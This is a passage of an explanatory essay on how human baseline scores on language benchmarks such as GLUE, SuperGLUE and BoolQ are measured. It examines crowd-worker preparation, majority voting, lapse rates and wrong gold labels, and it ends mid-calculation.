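# Why human baselines on language benchmarks may understate what people can do

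## How a language benchmark gets its human score

A language benchmark is a shared set of questions about text, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmark makers also publish a human baseline, which is the score a particular group of people got under particular conditions. When a system passes this baseline, researchers and companies may describe the system as "superhuman". The people tested are often crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through an online platform and usually get only brief training. Some researchers therefore think the baseline probably understates what people could score with better training, clearer instructions or more reason to try. If they are right, a system can beat the baseline and still read less well than an attentive person.

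*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives the standard definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task and that a research community has adopted as a shared basis for comparison. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish the benchmark from the task. For example, answering multiple-choice questions about a passage is a task, and the Cosmos benchmark tests it by measuring accuracy on one sample of passages, all from English personal narratives. Bowman and Dahl add that no general method can prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task. The same caution applies to the human baseline, which records how some people did on the benchmark's sample.

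An item is a question together with its text. The gold label is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, whether or not it is right. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) explains that benchmark makers often keep the test data private so that every system faces the same unbiased test. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of eight English tasks whose test items anyone can download without the gold labels. Each user may submit answers at most twice a day and six times a month. By early 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model led the SuperGLUE leaderboard with 90.3, against 89.8 for the human baseline. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that a higher average did not mean that systems had passed people on every task.

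### One question, from its author to the human score

In one invented item, the passage reads, "The ferry to Corrin runs daily from April to October. In winter it runs at weekends only, weather permitting." The statement reads, "Visitors can reach Corrin by ferry in January." The reader must answer true or false.

The statement's writer marks it true, and other people may then check it. SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The researchers sent about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each. A label became the gold label if it got at least three of the five votes, including the writer's. Suppose three of the four checkers call the ferry statement true, but the fourth stops reading at "April to October" and answers false. The gold label is then "true", by four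 votes to one. All five people agreed on 58% of the checked pairs in SNLI. The vote overruled the writer on another 6.8%. No label got three votes on about 2%, and the researchers left those pairs out of their tests.

Collecting five labels for each item costs money, so some benchmark makers collect only one. In *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, a single annotator decided whether it was clear, searched a Wikipedia article for a passage that answered it, and marked "yes" or "no", which became the gold label. If the hasty reader had been the only annotator of the ferry item, its gold label would be "false", and every careful reader afterwards would lose a point on it.

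The human baseline is usually collected after the gold labels and from different people. When Wang and colleagues added BoolQ to SuperGLUE, they drew 100 of its 3,245 test items at random and collected five workers' answers to each. They scored the majority vote, the answer most workers gave, as if one person had given it. It matched the gold label on 89.0% of the items.

Suppose the ferry item were in such a sample, with "true" as its gold label, and three workers answered true and two answered false. The majority vote would earn the full point, while the workers' individual scores would average 0.6. Averaging individual scores gives the single-rater score, which can be well below the majority-vote score even though both use the same answers.

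### The choices behind a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, lists what readers need to know about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the testing conditions, the summary statistic, and any difference from the test the AI took. Older language benchmarks show why readers need these details. SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8 is an equally weighted average over eight tasks, and several research teams obtained the task scores in quite different ways.

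*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes how benchmark creators hired different people to set their human baselines. Four native speakers supplied the baseline for MultiRC, a test of reading across several sentences. For ReCoRD, in which the reader fills in a missing name in a news story, the researchers hired 2,257 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work. Those workers needed a record of at least 50 tasks, with 95% of them accepted. A good record does not guarantee attention, though. Bowman and colleagues also filtered strictly on past approval at first but still found random guessing in an early batch, and then limited the checking to about 30 workers they trusted.

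Pay also varied widely. The ReCoRD workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while Wang and colleagues paid $23.75 an hour for the tasks they measured themselves. For the first version of SQuAD, a reading test in which workers mark the answer in a paragraph, the rate was $9 an hour, with advice to finish five questions in two minutes. Some researchers tie pay to the answers workers give. In the checking round for MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI, the researchers labeled 1% of the items themselves and paid workers a $1 bonus for each match, according to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Such a bonus rewards workers for being careful, but also for correctly guessing what the researchers think.

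Training matters because the correct answer to many items depends on a label convention, the often unwritten rule that a dataset's makers used to assign its gold labels. On the ferry item, the answer depends on whether the convention allows "true" when the passage says "weather permitting". Wang and colleagues gave their workers written instructions, a page of common questions, and up to 30 practice items with a button that revealed the gold label. One of the four worked examples in the BoolQ instructions asks whether a wolverine is the same as a badger, given a passage that puts both in the same family. The instructions explain that belonging to one family does not make them the same animal. To reach the paid test, a worker had to complete at least five practice items and score at or above the median. That cut could remove up to about half of those who practiced, so the score describes a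 selected group. Wang and colleagues still warned that their human baselines were "subject to the clarity of our instructions" and to the workers' engagement and ability.

The precision of the human score depends on how many test items people answer. If they score 89% on 100 items, random sampling of the items alone gives a margin of error of about six points either way. Systems answer the whole test set, so the human and system scores also come from different sets of items.

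The last choice is whether to score people individually or to score their vote. The 80% for WiC, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, is the average of four people's scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. BoolQ's 89.0% is the score of a vote among five people. A vote is usually more accurate than the typical voter because the others can outvote one person's mistake. The two figures therefore measure different things, but the leaderboard lists both and includes them in the same average.

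Whether the raters helped to write the answer key also matters. In SNLI, an individual's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, but that individual's own vote had counted toward the gold label. *QuALITY* (2021) avoided this overlap in its test with long passages by using three new annotators for each of 367 questions. Their labels had played no part in the key, and their majority vote scored 93.5%.

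Testing conditions alone can change a score substantially. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement. It tested people on the same questions about images under four conditions, varying whether they saw the image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and whether the question came before or after the image. Accuracy differed by 14 points overall and by as much as 24 points on a single benchmark. Readers of text rarely face an 80-millisecond limit, so the size of the effect does not carry over to language benchmarks, but the experiment shows that a human score is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which it was measured.

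### Accuracy, F1, Matthews correlation and kappa

Accuracy is the share of items on which the answer matches the gold label. It is easy to understand, but it can overstate skill when one answer is more common. In BoolQ's training data, 62% of the gold labels are "yes", so a worker who answered "yes" to everything without reading would score about 62% on a test with the same mix.

F1 is calculated for one possible answer at a time, such as "yes". Precision is the share of the worker's "yes" answers that match the key, recall is the share of the key's "yes" items that the worker also marked "yes", and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The worker who always says "yes" has a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.77.

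The Matthews correlation measures how closely the answers follow the gold labels across both kinds of item. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. A worker who always answers "yes" gets 0 by convention.

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and is calculated as (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Researchers mostly use it for inter-annotator agreement, which is how often raters give the same answer. In SNLI, kappa was 0.70 overall, 0.77 for contradictions and 0.60 for "neutral" pairs, where the first sentence does not settle whether the second is true. A high kappa does not show that the raters are right, because they may share a misreading.

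### Four quantities called "human performance"

The first is the typical worker's score, a single-rater score such as WiC's 80%. It predicts how well another person from the same pool would do after the same preparation.

The second is the score of a trained and attentive panel, whose members know the label convention, take their time and resolve their disagreements. BoolQ offers a rough measurement. Three of its authors labeled 110 random items and conferred wherever they disagreed. The dataset's labels matched their agreed answers on 90% of the items, which Clark and colleagues reported as human accuracy. Because agreement is symmetric, the panel would also have scored 90% against the dataset's labels. The crowd scored 89.0% on a different sample, which is only slightly lower.

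The third is the score that the best reader could reach with unlimited time. Declerck and colleagues contrast chess, where the computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, with language research, where the "human baseline" is often a vague estimate that systems simply have to beat. None of the human baselines above came from a search for the best reader. An average over ordinary participants cannot establish a human ceiling, which is a claimed upper limit on human or machine scores. Kang and colleagues say that even their most favorable condition is "not a human ceiling", because participants could not zoom in.

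The fourth is the score a faultless reader would get against an imperfect answer key. Of the 11 BoolQ items on which the panel and the key differed, five were plain errors by the annotator and six were ambiguous or debatable. A faultless reader would lose the five and perhaps some of the six, scoring between 90% and about 95%. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) reports that most of a group of five annotators reversed the original answer on 6.5% of the BoolQ questions that all five had checked. Both checks were small, but they suggest that much of the gap between BoolQ's human baseline and 100% comes from the key, and that better-paid or better-trained workers could not have closed that part. A system can in principle score higher than a faultless reader if it learns from the training data to repeat the key's mistakes. Bowman and Dahl note that nobody can measure the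 true upper limit for a task.

### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether published human baselines are too low or too high, and by how much. Some think crowd workers' scores understate what people can do. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) called their own human baseline for GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, conservative, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay held scores down on several tasks. Others think common procedures inflate human scores, for instance when researchers drop the items that people get wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured a single-rater score of 80.3% on 315 simple questions. The score was 90.8% on the 136 questions they kept after removing those that fewer than three of four people solved and those with ambiguous wording or faulty answers. Still other researchers think there is no single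 ceiling where people reasonably disagree. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would probably say no, but some officials have argued yes. On such items, a system can outscore every individual by learning which answer is usual, because each person reports only their own reading.

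## The GLUE study that called its own human score conservative

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a 2018 collection of nine English tasks with one public leaderboard. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it entirely from existing datasets. A system's overall score is the plain average of its nine task scores. If a task has two measures, its score is their average. The paper gave a human score only for a separate diagnostic set, on which six language researchers labeled 50 sentence pairs.

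The best average score on the GLUE leaderboard rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by May 24, 2019. It was hard to tell how much better people could do, because research teams had measured human performance on only some of the tasks, and by very different methods. Nangia and Bowman therefore tested crowd workers on all nine tasks in the same way. The workers averaged 87.1, which the researchers called a conservative estimate because the workers were not experts and had very little training.

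They compared the workers with two systems, BERT and BigBird. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers fine-tune it for a task by training it further on that task's labeled examples. BigBird, a variant of BERT, led the leaderboard at the time.

### How the workers were prepared and scored

Nangia and Bowman hired the workers through Hybrid, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. For each task, a worker read a short page of instructions and then labeled 20 practice items, five to a page. The items came from the task's development set, a labeled set that model builders use to check their systems. A "Show" button on each page revealed the gold labels. Only workers who got at least 65% of the practice items right could go on to the main task.

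The platform could not fully prevent workers from changing their answers after seeing the gold labels, so a worker could pass by copying. Nangia and Bowman knew this and deliberately kept the pass mark low, intending it only to encourage a reasonable effort. Workers who passed could not start the main task immediately because the team had no automatic way to add them to its list of qualified workers, according to NYU's *RTE FAQ*, a help page for workers on one of the tasks. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour in training and $17 an hour in the main task.

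In the main task, workers labeled 500 random items from each test set except WNLI's, which is so small that they labeled 145 items, nearly all of it. Five workers labeled each item, and their majority vote became the human answer. MNLI has three possible answers, and about 2% of its items ended in a tie, which Nangia and Bowman settled in favor of the answer more common in the development set. For STS-B, where workers rate similarity on a scale, they averaged the five ratings. GLUE's organizers then scored the human answers privately against the test labels.

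| Task | What the worker decides | Measure | Workers | BERT | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | Matthews correlation × 100 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a movie review positive? | Accuracy | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | Accuracy / F1 | 80.8 / 86.3 | 85.4 / 89.3 | 88.2 / 91.1 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences? | Two correlations × 100 | 92.7 / 92.6 | 87.6 / 86.5 | 89.5 / 89.0 |
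| QQP | Do these two questions ask the same thing? | Accuracy / F1 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.3 / 72.1 | 89.6 / 72.7 |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | Accuracy on two test sets | 92.0 / 92.8 | 86.7 / 85.9 | 87.9 / 87.4 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | Accuracy | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | Accuracy | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
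| WNLI | Is this the right reading of the pronoun? | Accuracy | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Average | | | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 |

The workers beat both systems on six tasks and lost to both on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. The QNLI comparison with BigBird is uneven because the workers and BERT were tested on the original version of the task and BigBird on a revised one. BERT scored 1.6 points higher on the revised version.

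The human lead over BigBird, the leading system in May 2019, depended heavily on WNLI, a small task where the workers were 30.8 points ahead. On the other eight tasks combined, the two were about level, with the workers averaging 85.9 and BigBird 86.2.

### The question-paraphrase task

The workers trailed BERT the most on QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. BERT's accuracy was 8.9 points higher than theirs, and its F1 was 12.6 points higher. With 500 items, the margin of error on the workers' accuracy is about 3.5 points either way, so chance does not explain the difference.

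The instructions, from the NYU Center for Data Science, told workers to choose "same" if both questions would get the same answer, and "not same" if the answers could differ substantially. Four example pairs followed. In one "not same" pair, one question asked for a favorite character in the television series *Prison Break* and the other asked for its best-looking actor.

This rule looks clear until one applies it to real items. Nangia and Bowman printed 25 random pairs from the development set, and three of them show the difficulty:

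- "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" The gold label is "same".
- One question asks for the best affordable resorts in Goa, and the other for affordable and safe beach resorts there. The gold label is "same".
- One question asks which European countries give Indian citizens a mostly free university education, and the other asks which countries give Indian students a free education. The gold label is "not same".

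In each pair, one question is narrower than the other. A strict reader would answer "not same" three times, reasoning that a first interview calls for some special advice, that not every resort is on a beach, and that not every country is in Europe. That reader would get one item right. A relaxed reader would answer "same" three times and get two right. To get all three, a reader has to know that "first" and "beach" don't change the label in this dataset but "European" does. This is a label convention of the kind described earlier, and the workers had 20 examples to learn it from, while BERT had 364,000.

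Nangia and Bowman could not state the convention either. They had no access to the material Quora's annotators had used, and they found it difficult to write concise instructions that matched the labels. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (Sharma, Graesser and colleagues, 2019), which Nangia co-wrote, also found some subjectivity in the labeling.

The scores indicate that the workers called pairs "same" more readily than the key did. F1 for the answer "same" equals 2*S* / (2*S* + *E*), where *S* is the number of pairs that both the worker or model and the key call "same", and *E* is the number of errors. The workers made 19.6 errors per 100 pairs and had an F1 of 59.5, so their *S* was about 14. BERT made 10.7 errors per 100, and its *S* was also about 14. The workers therefore found roughly as many of the real duplicates as BERT did, and nearly all of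 their additional errors were pairs that they called "same" and the key called "not same".

Careless answers would produce a similar pattern, though, because most pairs in the test set are "not same" and random errors would mostly occur on those pairs. The calculation also depends on the workers' 500 pairs being typical of the whole test set. The result is consistent with the workers following a different convention, but other evidence is needed to rule out carelessness.

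### Items on which all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman looked for that evidence by rescoring only the items on which all five workers had given the same answer. They reasoned that this would remove both items that the instructions did not settle and items that people understood but found hard or uncertain. BERT had learned every task except WNLI from thousands of labeled examples, so unclear instructions should not have hurt it on those tasks. If the workers improved much more than BERT on the unanimous items, unclear instructions had probably lowered their scores, but if BERT improved as much as they did, the removed items were probably just hard. BERT's developers agreed to the test, and the GLUE team supplied the scores.

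| Accuracy | Workers, all items | Workers, unanimous items | BERT, all items | BERT, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 80.8 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| QQP | 80.4 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 92.5 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| MNLI (first test set) | 92.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 96.4 |

The workers gained about nine points on both MRPC and QQP, where BERT gained three to four. They overtook BERT on MRPC and QNLI but stayed behind on QQP. Across all nine tasks, the human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5. The gap grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points, an increase of 3.6. The paper's text gives the increase as 3.1, but recalculating the averages from the task scores confirms the larger figure.

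The rise in the human score proves little by itself, because removing items with three-to-two votes would raise the score on almost any test, even one with perfect instructions. At least two of the five people are wrong on each of those items, and the majority is more likely to be wrong than when everyone agrees. The 93.7 is therefore not an estimate of what better-prepared workers would score on GLUE.

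The comparison with BERT answers part of this objection. BERT did almost as well on MRPC and QQP with the split items as without them, so those items were not simply hard for every reader. On MNLI, however, removing the split items raised BERT's score by 9.7 points and the workers' by 6.5, as one would expect if those items were hard for both.

Inattention remains a possible explanation, however. If one of five workers clicks the wrong answer by accident, the item drops out of the unanimous set. Removing many such items raises the human score but doesn't change BERT's, because BERT's errors are unrelated to workers' slips. The selection also favors the workers more generally, because it uses their agreement and not BERT's. If Nangia and Bowman had trained BERT five times and kept the items on which all five versions agreed, BERT's score would probably have risen more.

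All five workers still agreed on an answer that contradicted the answer key on 10.6% of the QQP items and 9.8% of the MRPC items, compared with 1.5% for MNLI and none for the movie reviews. Five people making random mistakes will rarely all give the same wrong answer, so inattention cannot explain the rates on QQP and MRPC. Either the workers shared an understanding of the task that differed from the one behind the key, or the key was wrong.

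BERT's results also help to separate these two possibilities. BERT matched the key on 92.5% of the unanimous QQP items, against 89.4% for the workers, so on at least 3% of these items it gave the key's answer when all five people gave the other one. A system can learn a convention, or a mistake that the annotators made regularly, but it cannot learn to predict purely random mistakes in a key. This supports Nangia and Bowman's view that imprecise guidelines held the workers back on QQP, although they did not report how many items were unanimous, so the margin of error is unknown.

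### Crowd workers and linguists on the same task

Nangia and Bowman could compare their crowd workers with better-trained people on one task, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). It contains example sentences from linguistics books and articles, and the gold label is usually the original author's judgment. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) asked five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, to judge 200 of the sentences. The students' majority vote had a Matthews correlation of 71.3 with the gold labels, on GLUE's scale of −100 to 100. The crowd workers' vote scored 66.4. Nangia and Bowman attributed the 4.9-point difference to expertise and took it as further support for calling their baseline conservative.

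It is plausible that the students were better judges than the crowd workers, and even individual students, who averaged 69.7, did better than the vote of five workers. But the two groups judged different samples, the students' from the development set and the workers' from the test set. The students' vote agreed with the key on 87% of 200 sentences, and that percentage alone has a margin of error of almost five points either way. With samples of this size, a difference of 4.9 points in correlation could be due to chance.

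The two groups also answered different questions. The students judged whether a sentence was acceptable, while the crowd workers decided whether a native English speaker had said it, with "The problem perceives easily" as an example of one that a native speaker would not say. The rewording avoids a technical term, but it changes the question, because native speakers can produce odd sentences and foreign speakers can produce perfect ones. Some of the difference between the groups may come from this wording and not from the students' knowledge of grammar.

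The experts' score is also in some doubt. *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2019) lists the same average of 69.7 for the individual experts but 76.1 for their majority vote. That figure would roughly double the experts' lead over the crowd, to 9.7 points.

Warstadt and colleagues described their experts' vote as "a rough upper bound on human performance", yet 13% of the gold labels contradicted it. They estimated that errors in scanning the original books and articles explained one or two of those 13 points, and attributed the rest to missing context or to differences between the author's dialect and the students'. More training in grammar would not remove any of these causes. The CoLA result suggests that expertise can raise a human score by several points, but that the answer key soon limits further gains.

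### BERT with fewer examples

The workers saw 20 labeled examples of each task, while BERT was fine-tuned on between 634 and 393,000. To make the comparison more even, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT again on at most 5,000, 1,000 and 500 examples per task.

| Examples per task | GLUE average | MRPC accuracy | QQP accuracy | MNLI accuracy (first test set) | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all available | 80.5 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 60.5 |
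| BERT, up to 5,000 | 75.8 | 85.4 | 82.2 | 76.4 | 57.6 |
| BERT, up to 1,000 | 70.7 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 66.5 | 49.0 |
| BERT, up to 500 | 68.5 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 61.8 | 37.2 |
| Workers, 20 | 87.1 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 66.4 |

With 1,000 training examples, BERT fell behind the workers on both MRPC and QQP. Its advantage on these paraphrase tasks therefore depended on having far more labeled examples than any worker saw. RTE and MNLI show a similar contrast without any new training. Both tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and people did about equally well on them, but BERT scored about 16 points lower on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples.

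The experiment shows that BERT learned slowly from examples, but not how much the workers lost by not knowing the conventions. BERT's score fell by 14 points on QQP when its training data was cut from the full set to 500 examples, but by 25 points on MNLI, where the workers had no apparent trouble with the convention. BERT needs labeled examples to learn the task itself, whereas a worker who reads the instructions already knows English and understands the question. The experiment also doesn't show how much the workers would have gained from several hundred more examples, and Nangia and Bowman said only that further training might have helped them learn the subtler definitions.

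### How conservative was 87.1?

The study gives good reason to think better-prepared people would have scored higher on some tasks. The case is strongest for QQP, where the workers followed a rule that did not match the labels, and reasonable for MRPC and CoLA. It is weak for the movie reviews and WNLI, where the workers were already close to 100%.

If trained people could match BERT on MRPC, QQP and QNLI, and the linguistics students' 71.3 on CoLA, with no change elsewhere, the human average would rise from 87.1 to about 89.4, mostly because of QQP. This is only a rough estimate, since the study doesn't show that people can learn Quora's convention as well as BERT did, and skilled readers might do better than BERT on the other two tasks. But it suggests that the baseline's known shortcomings lowered the human average by two or three points, much less than the 6.6 points by which the human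 score rose on the unanimous items.

Whether 87.1 is conservative also depends on whose ability it is supposed to represent. It is the score of a vote among five people. Nangia and Bowman did not publish the workers' individual scores, which were probably lower. The figure may well be lower than a trained panel could reach, but higher than a typical worker scored alone.

Nangia and Bowman wrote that BERT seemed "genuinely close to human performance" and that GLUE had limited headroom, meaning room for systems to improve before reaching the human score. But they also called that score conservative, and if it is too low, the true headroom is larger than the measured headroom. The small gap they found between people and machines is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't rule out that people could score much higher.

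On June 6, 2019, less than two weeks after the date Nangia and Bowman gave for their leaderboard figures, a Microsoft system called MT-DNN scored 87.6 on GLUE. Microsoft (2019) attributed the improvement mainly to a new method for WNLI, which raised the score on that task from 65.1 to 89.0. Because GLUE weights every task equally, this added about 2.7 points to the average. Without it, the system would have scored about 84.9 and remained below the human baseline. Microsoft announced that it had surpassed "the conservative estimate for human performance" and called the result a milestone.

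By early July, the best score was 88.4. The system behind it exceeded the workers on only four of the nine tasks, according to the SuperGLUE paper. On RTE, the best system still trailed people by more than seven points. The paper described the level that systems had passed as that of "non-expert humans", which fits the workers who took the test. Wang and colleagues reused the two-step procedure of training and annotation for several human baselines in that paper. Microsoft's DeBERTa later reached 90.8 on GLUE, as the technology news site Gilbane reported, passing the hypothetical 89.4 too.

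## What inattention, shared misreading and wrong labels do to a score

The GLUE study could not fully separate careless answers from a different understanding of the task. The distinction matters because combining several workers' answers affects the two kinds of error differently. Simple probability calculations show this difference, as well as how a faulty answer key and the luck of the sample can change a score. The error rates below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

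### Lapses and the single-rater score

Some crowd workers answer items without really attempting them, and a few do so deliberately, choosing bad labels to maximize their pay, according to Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. The lapse rate, *L*, is the share of items that a worker treats this way. Let *p* be the worker's accuracy on the items they do attempt, and *k* the number of possible answers. If lapses fall on items at random, and the worker then picks each answer equally often, the expected score is

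(1 − *L*)*p* + *L*/*k*.

A worker who is 95% accurate when paying attention, but guesses at random on a tenth of the items in a true/false test, would score 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 90.5% on average, a loss of 4.5 points. With four possible answers, the loss would be 7 points because a guess is less likely to be right.

The score alone does not show how often workers lapsed. A worker who never lapses but reads with 90.5% accuracy gets the same score as one who reads with 99% accuracy but lapses on about 17% of the items. Anyone who calls a baseline conservative because the workers were inattentive therefore needs separate evidence of how often they lapsed.

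Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use a similar model, in which a worker answers honestly on some items and gives uninformative answers on the rest. Their model also covers workers who copy from a language model. One study they cite found that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers did this on a summarization task. When workers copy, the term *L*/*k* becomes *L* times the language model's accuracy, so lapses raise the "human" score if the language model is more accurate than the worker.

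### What a majority vote removes

Suppose five workers each score 90.5% and make their errors independently, so that one worker's mistake on an item says nothing about whether the others will get it wrong. The vote is right when at least three of them are right. With *q* for each worker's accuracy, the probability is

*q*⁵ + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² ≈ 0.993.

Without any lapses, five 95% readers would get 99.9%. The same lapses that cost each individual 4.5 points cost the vote about 0.6.

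The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters choose between two answers, err independently and each have the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that voters are independent just because they do not influence one another. Shared evidence or a shared way of thinking can lead people who never meet to make the same mistake.

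Crowd workers on one task all read the same instructions. If those instructions do not explain how to treat "weather permitting" in the ferry item, five attentive people may all answer "false" when the key is "true". Suppose this happens on a tenth of the items, and the workers also lapse as before. The vote is then right on 99.3% of the other items and almost never right on the misread ones, for a total of about 89%. Adding workers helps little because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group is about "as good as the facts" its members share. A hundred workers per item would raise the total only to about 90%.

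| Five workers, true/false items, 95% accuracy when attentive | Average single-rater score | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| No lapses | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Each guesses on a different random tenth of the items | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| All guess on the same tenth | 90.5% | 94.9% |
| Random lapses as in the second row, and all misread the convention on a tenth | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Each guesses on a random 60% of the items | 68.0% | 80.9% |
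| Three guess on every item, two never lapse | 68.0% | 83.8% |

Voting thus removes most errors caused by independent carelessness but none caused by a shared misunderstanding, so low engagement mainly threatens single-rater scores, while bad instructions can lower both single-rater and voted scores. The misreading in the fourth row takes 8.1 points off the single-rater score and 9.9 off the vote. The vote loses more because workers who misread the task occasionally give the right answer by accident, which raises the single-rater score but rarely changes the vote.

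The GLUE and BoolQ baselines are both votes among five people, so occasional inattention is unlikely to have lowered them much, but unclear instructions could have lowered them a good deal. The QQP results fit this. When all five workers agreed on an item, they were wrong 10.6% of the time, whereas five independent workers with 80% accuracy would be wrong on about 0.1% of such items.

### When lapses coincide or most workers are careless

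Lapses probably cluster on certain items, since everyone is tempted to skip a long passage. The third row of the table shows the result when all five workers guess on the same items. The single-rater score stays at 90.5%, but the vote falls from 99.3% to 94.9%, because a vote among five guesses is no more accurate than one guess.

Hasty reading can lower a score more than guessing does. A worker who stops at "April to October" in the ferry passage will answer "false", a mistake other hasty workers also make. If each of them is wrong 80% of the time on the same tenth of the items, the majority vote is wrong on 94% of those items and scores about 90% overall. A researcher who sees only the answers can't tell this carelessness from a shared misreading.

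The last two rows of the table describe crowds in which most answers are guesses. The average worker is 68% accurate in both, and the vote still beats that average. But where three workers guess at everything, the vote scores 83.8%, well below the 95% of either attentive worker alone. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) shows that if everyone else guesses, the number of reliable workers a large crowd needs is around the square root of its size. With 100 perfect workers among 10,000, the vote would be wrong about 16% of the time, and with far fewer than 100 it would be little better than a coin toss.

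*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors are among AI systems. Nine language models labeled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI that 100 people had each labeled, and the majority human label served as the answer key. The models' vote matched the key on 72.0% of the pairs, while nine independent voters with the same error patterns would have matched it on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

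Kohli measures the loss by the number of effective votes, *v*/(1 + (*v* − 1)*r*), where *v* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset, and by the same formula five people would be equivalent to three to four. This estimate is rough because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing from the pooled answers. It is also probably too high, because the crowd's own majority served as the answer key, so a misreading shared by most of the crowd does not count as an error.

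A correlation figure cannot settle what voting will do, however. Votes with the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Take two crowds of workers who average 90%, with a correlation of one third between any two workers' errors:

- One crowd is always right on three quarters of the items and 60% accurate on the rest. Every item has a majority leaning the right way, so with enough voters the score approaches 100%.
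- The other is 95.8% accurate on nine tenths of the items and 38% accurate on the rest. Its vote can never get much beyond 90%, because on the last tenth more voters only make the wrong answer more certain.

The useful quantity for a human baseline is the share of items on which most workers tend to choose the wrong answer. Researchers can find those items only by comparing workers' votes with an answer key they trust.

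### Wrong gold labels

Now suppose the key itself is wrong on a share *e* of true/false items, and that its errors are unrelated to the workers' errors. A worker matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured score is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.05, the measured score is 90.5%, the same as a 10% lapse rate produced with a perfect key. Voting does not remove the loss from wrong labels. Five attentive workers voting together would score 94.9%, just under the 95% that a faultless reader gets. If the workers tend to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, the measured score will be higher than the formula gives.

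Random errors in the answer key also shrink the gap between two readers' scores, though the better reader still has the higher expected score. If their true accuracies differ by *d*, their expected scores differ by (1 − 2*e*)*d*, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. A ten-point gap becomes nine points when *e* is 0.05.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a related limit for AI systems. They assumed that the chance of a labelling error depends only on an item's true label, and that among items with the same true label, the key gives that label more often than any other. With unlimited test items, no system can then score above 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels in the key, and a perfect system scores exactly 1 − *e*. On a finite test, a system could score slightly above the limit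 by luck, but it could do so reliably only if it could predict the key's errors from the text.

Real keys often contain such errors, for instance when an annotator always treats "weather permitting" as a reason to answer "false". Imagine a key with errors on 5% of the items, of which three points follow patterns like this one and two are random. A faultless reader scores 95%. A system that has learned the patterns, but also misreads 2% of the items whose labels are correct, scores 96%:

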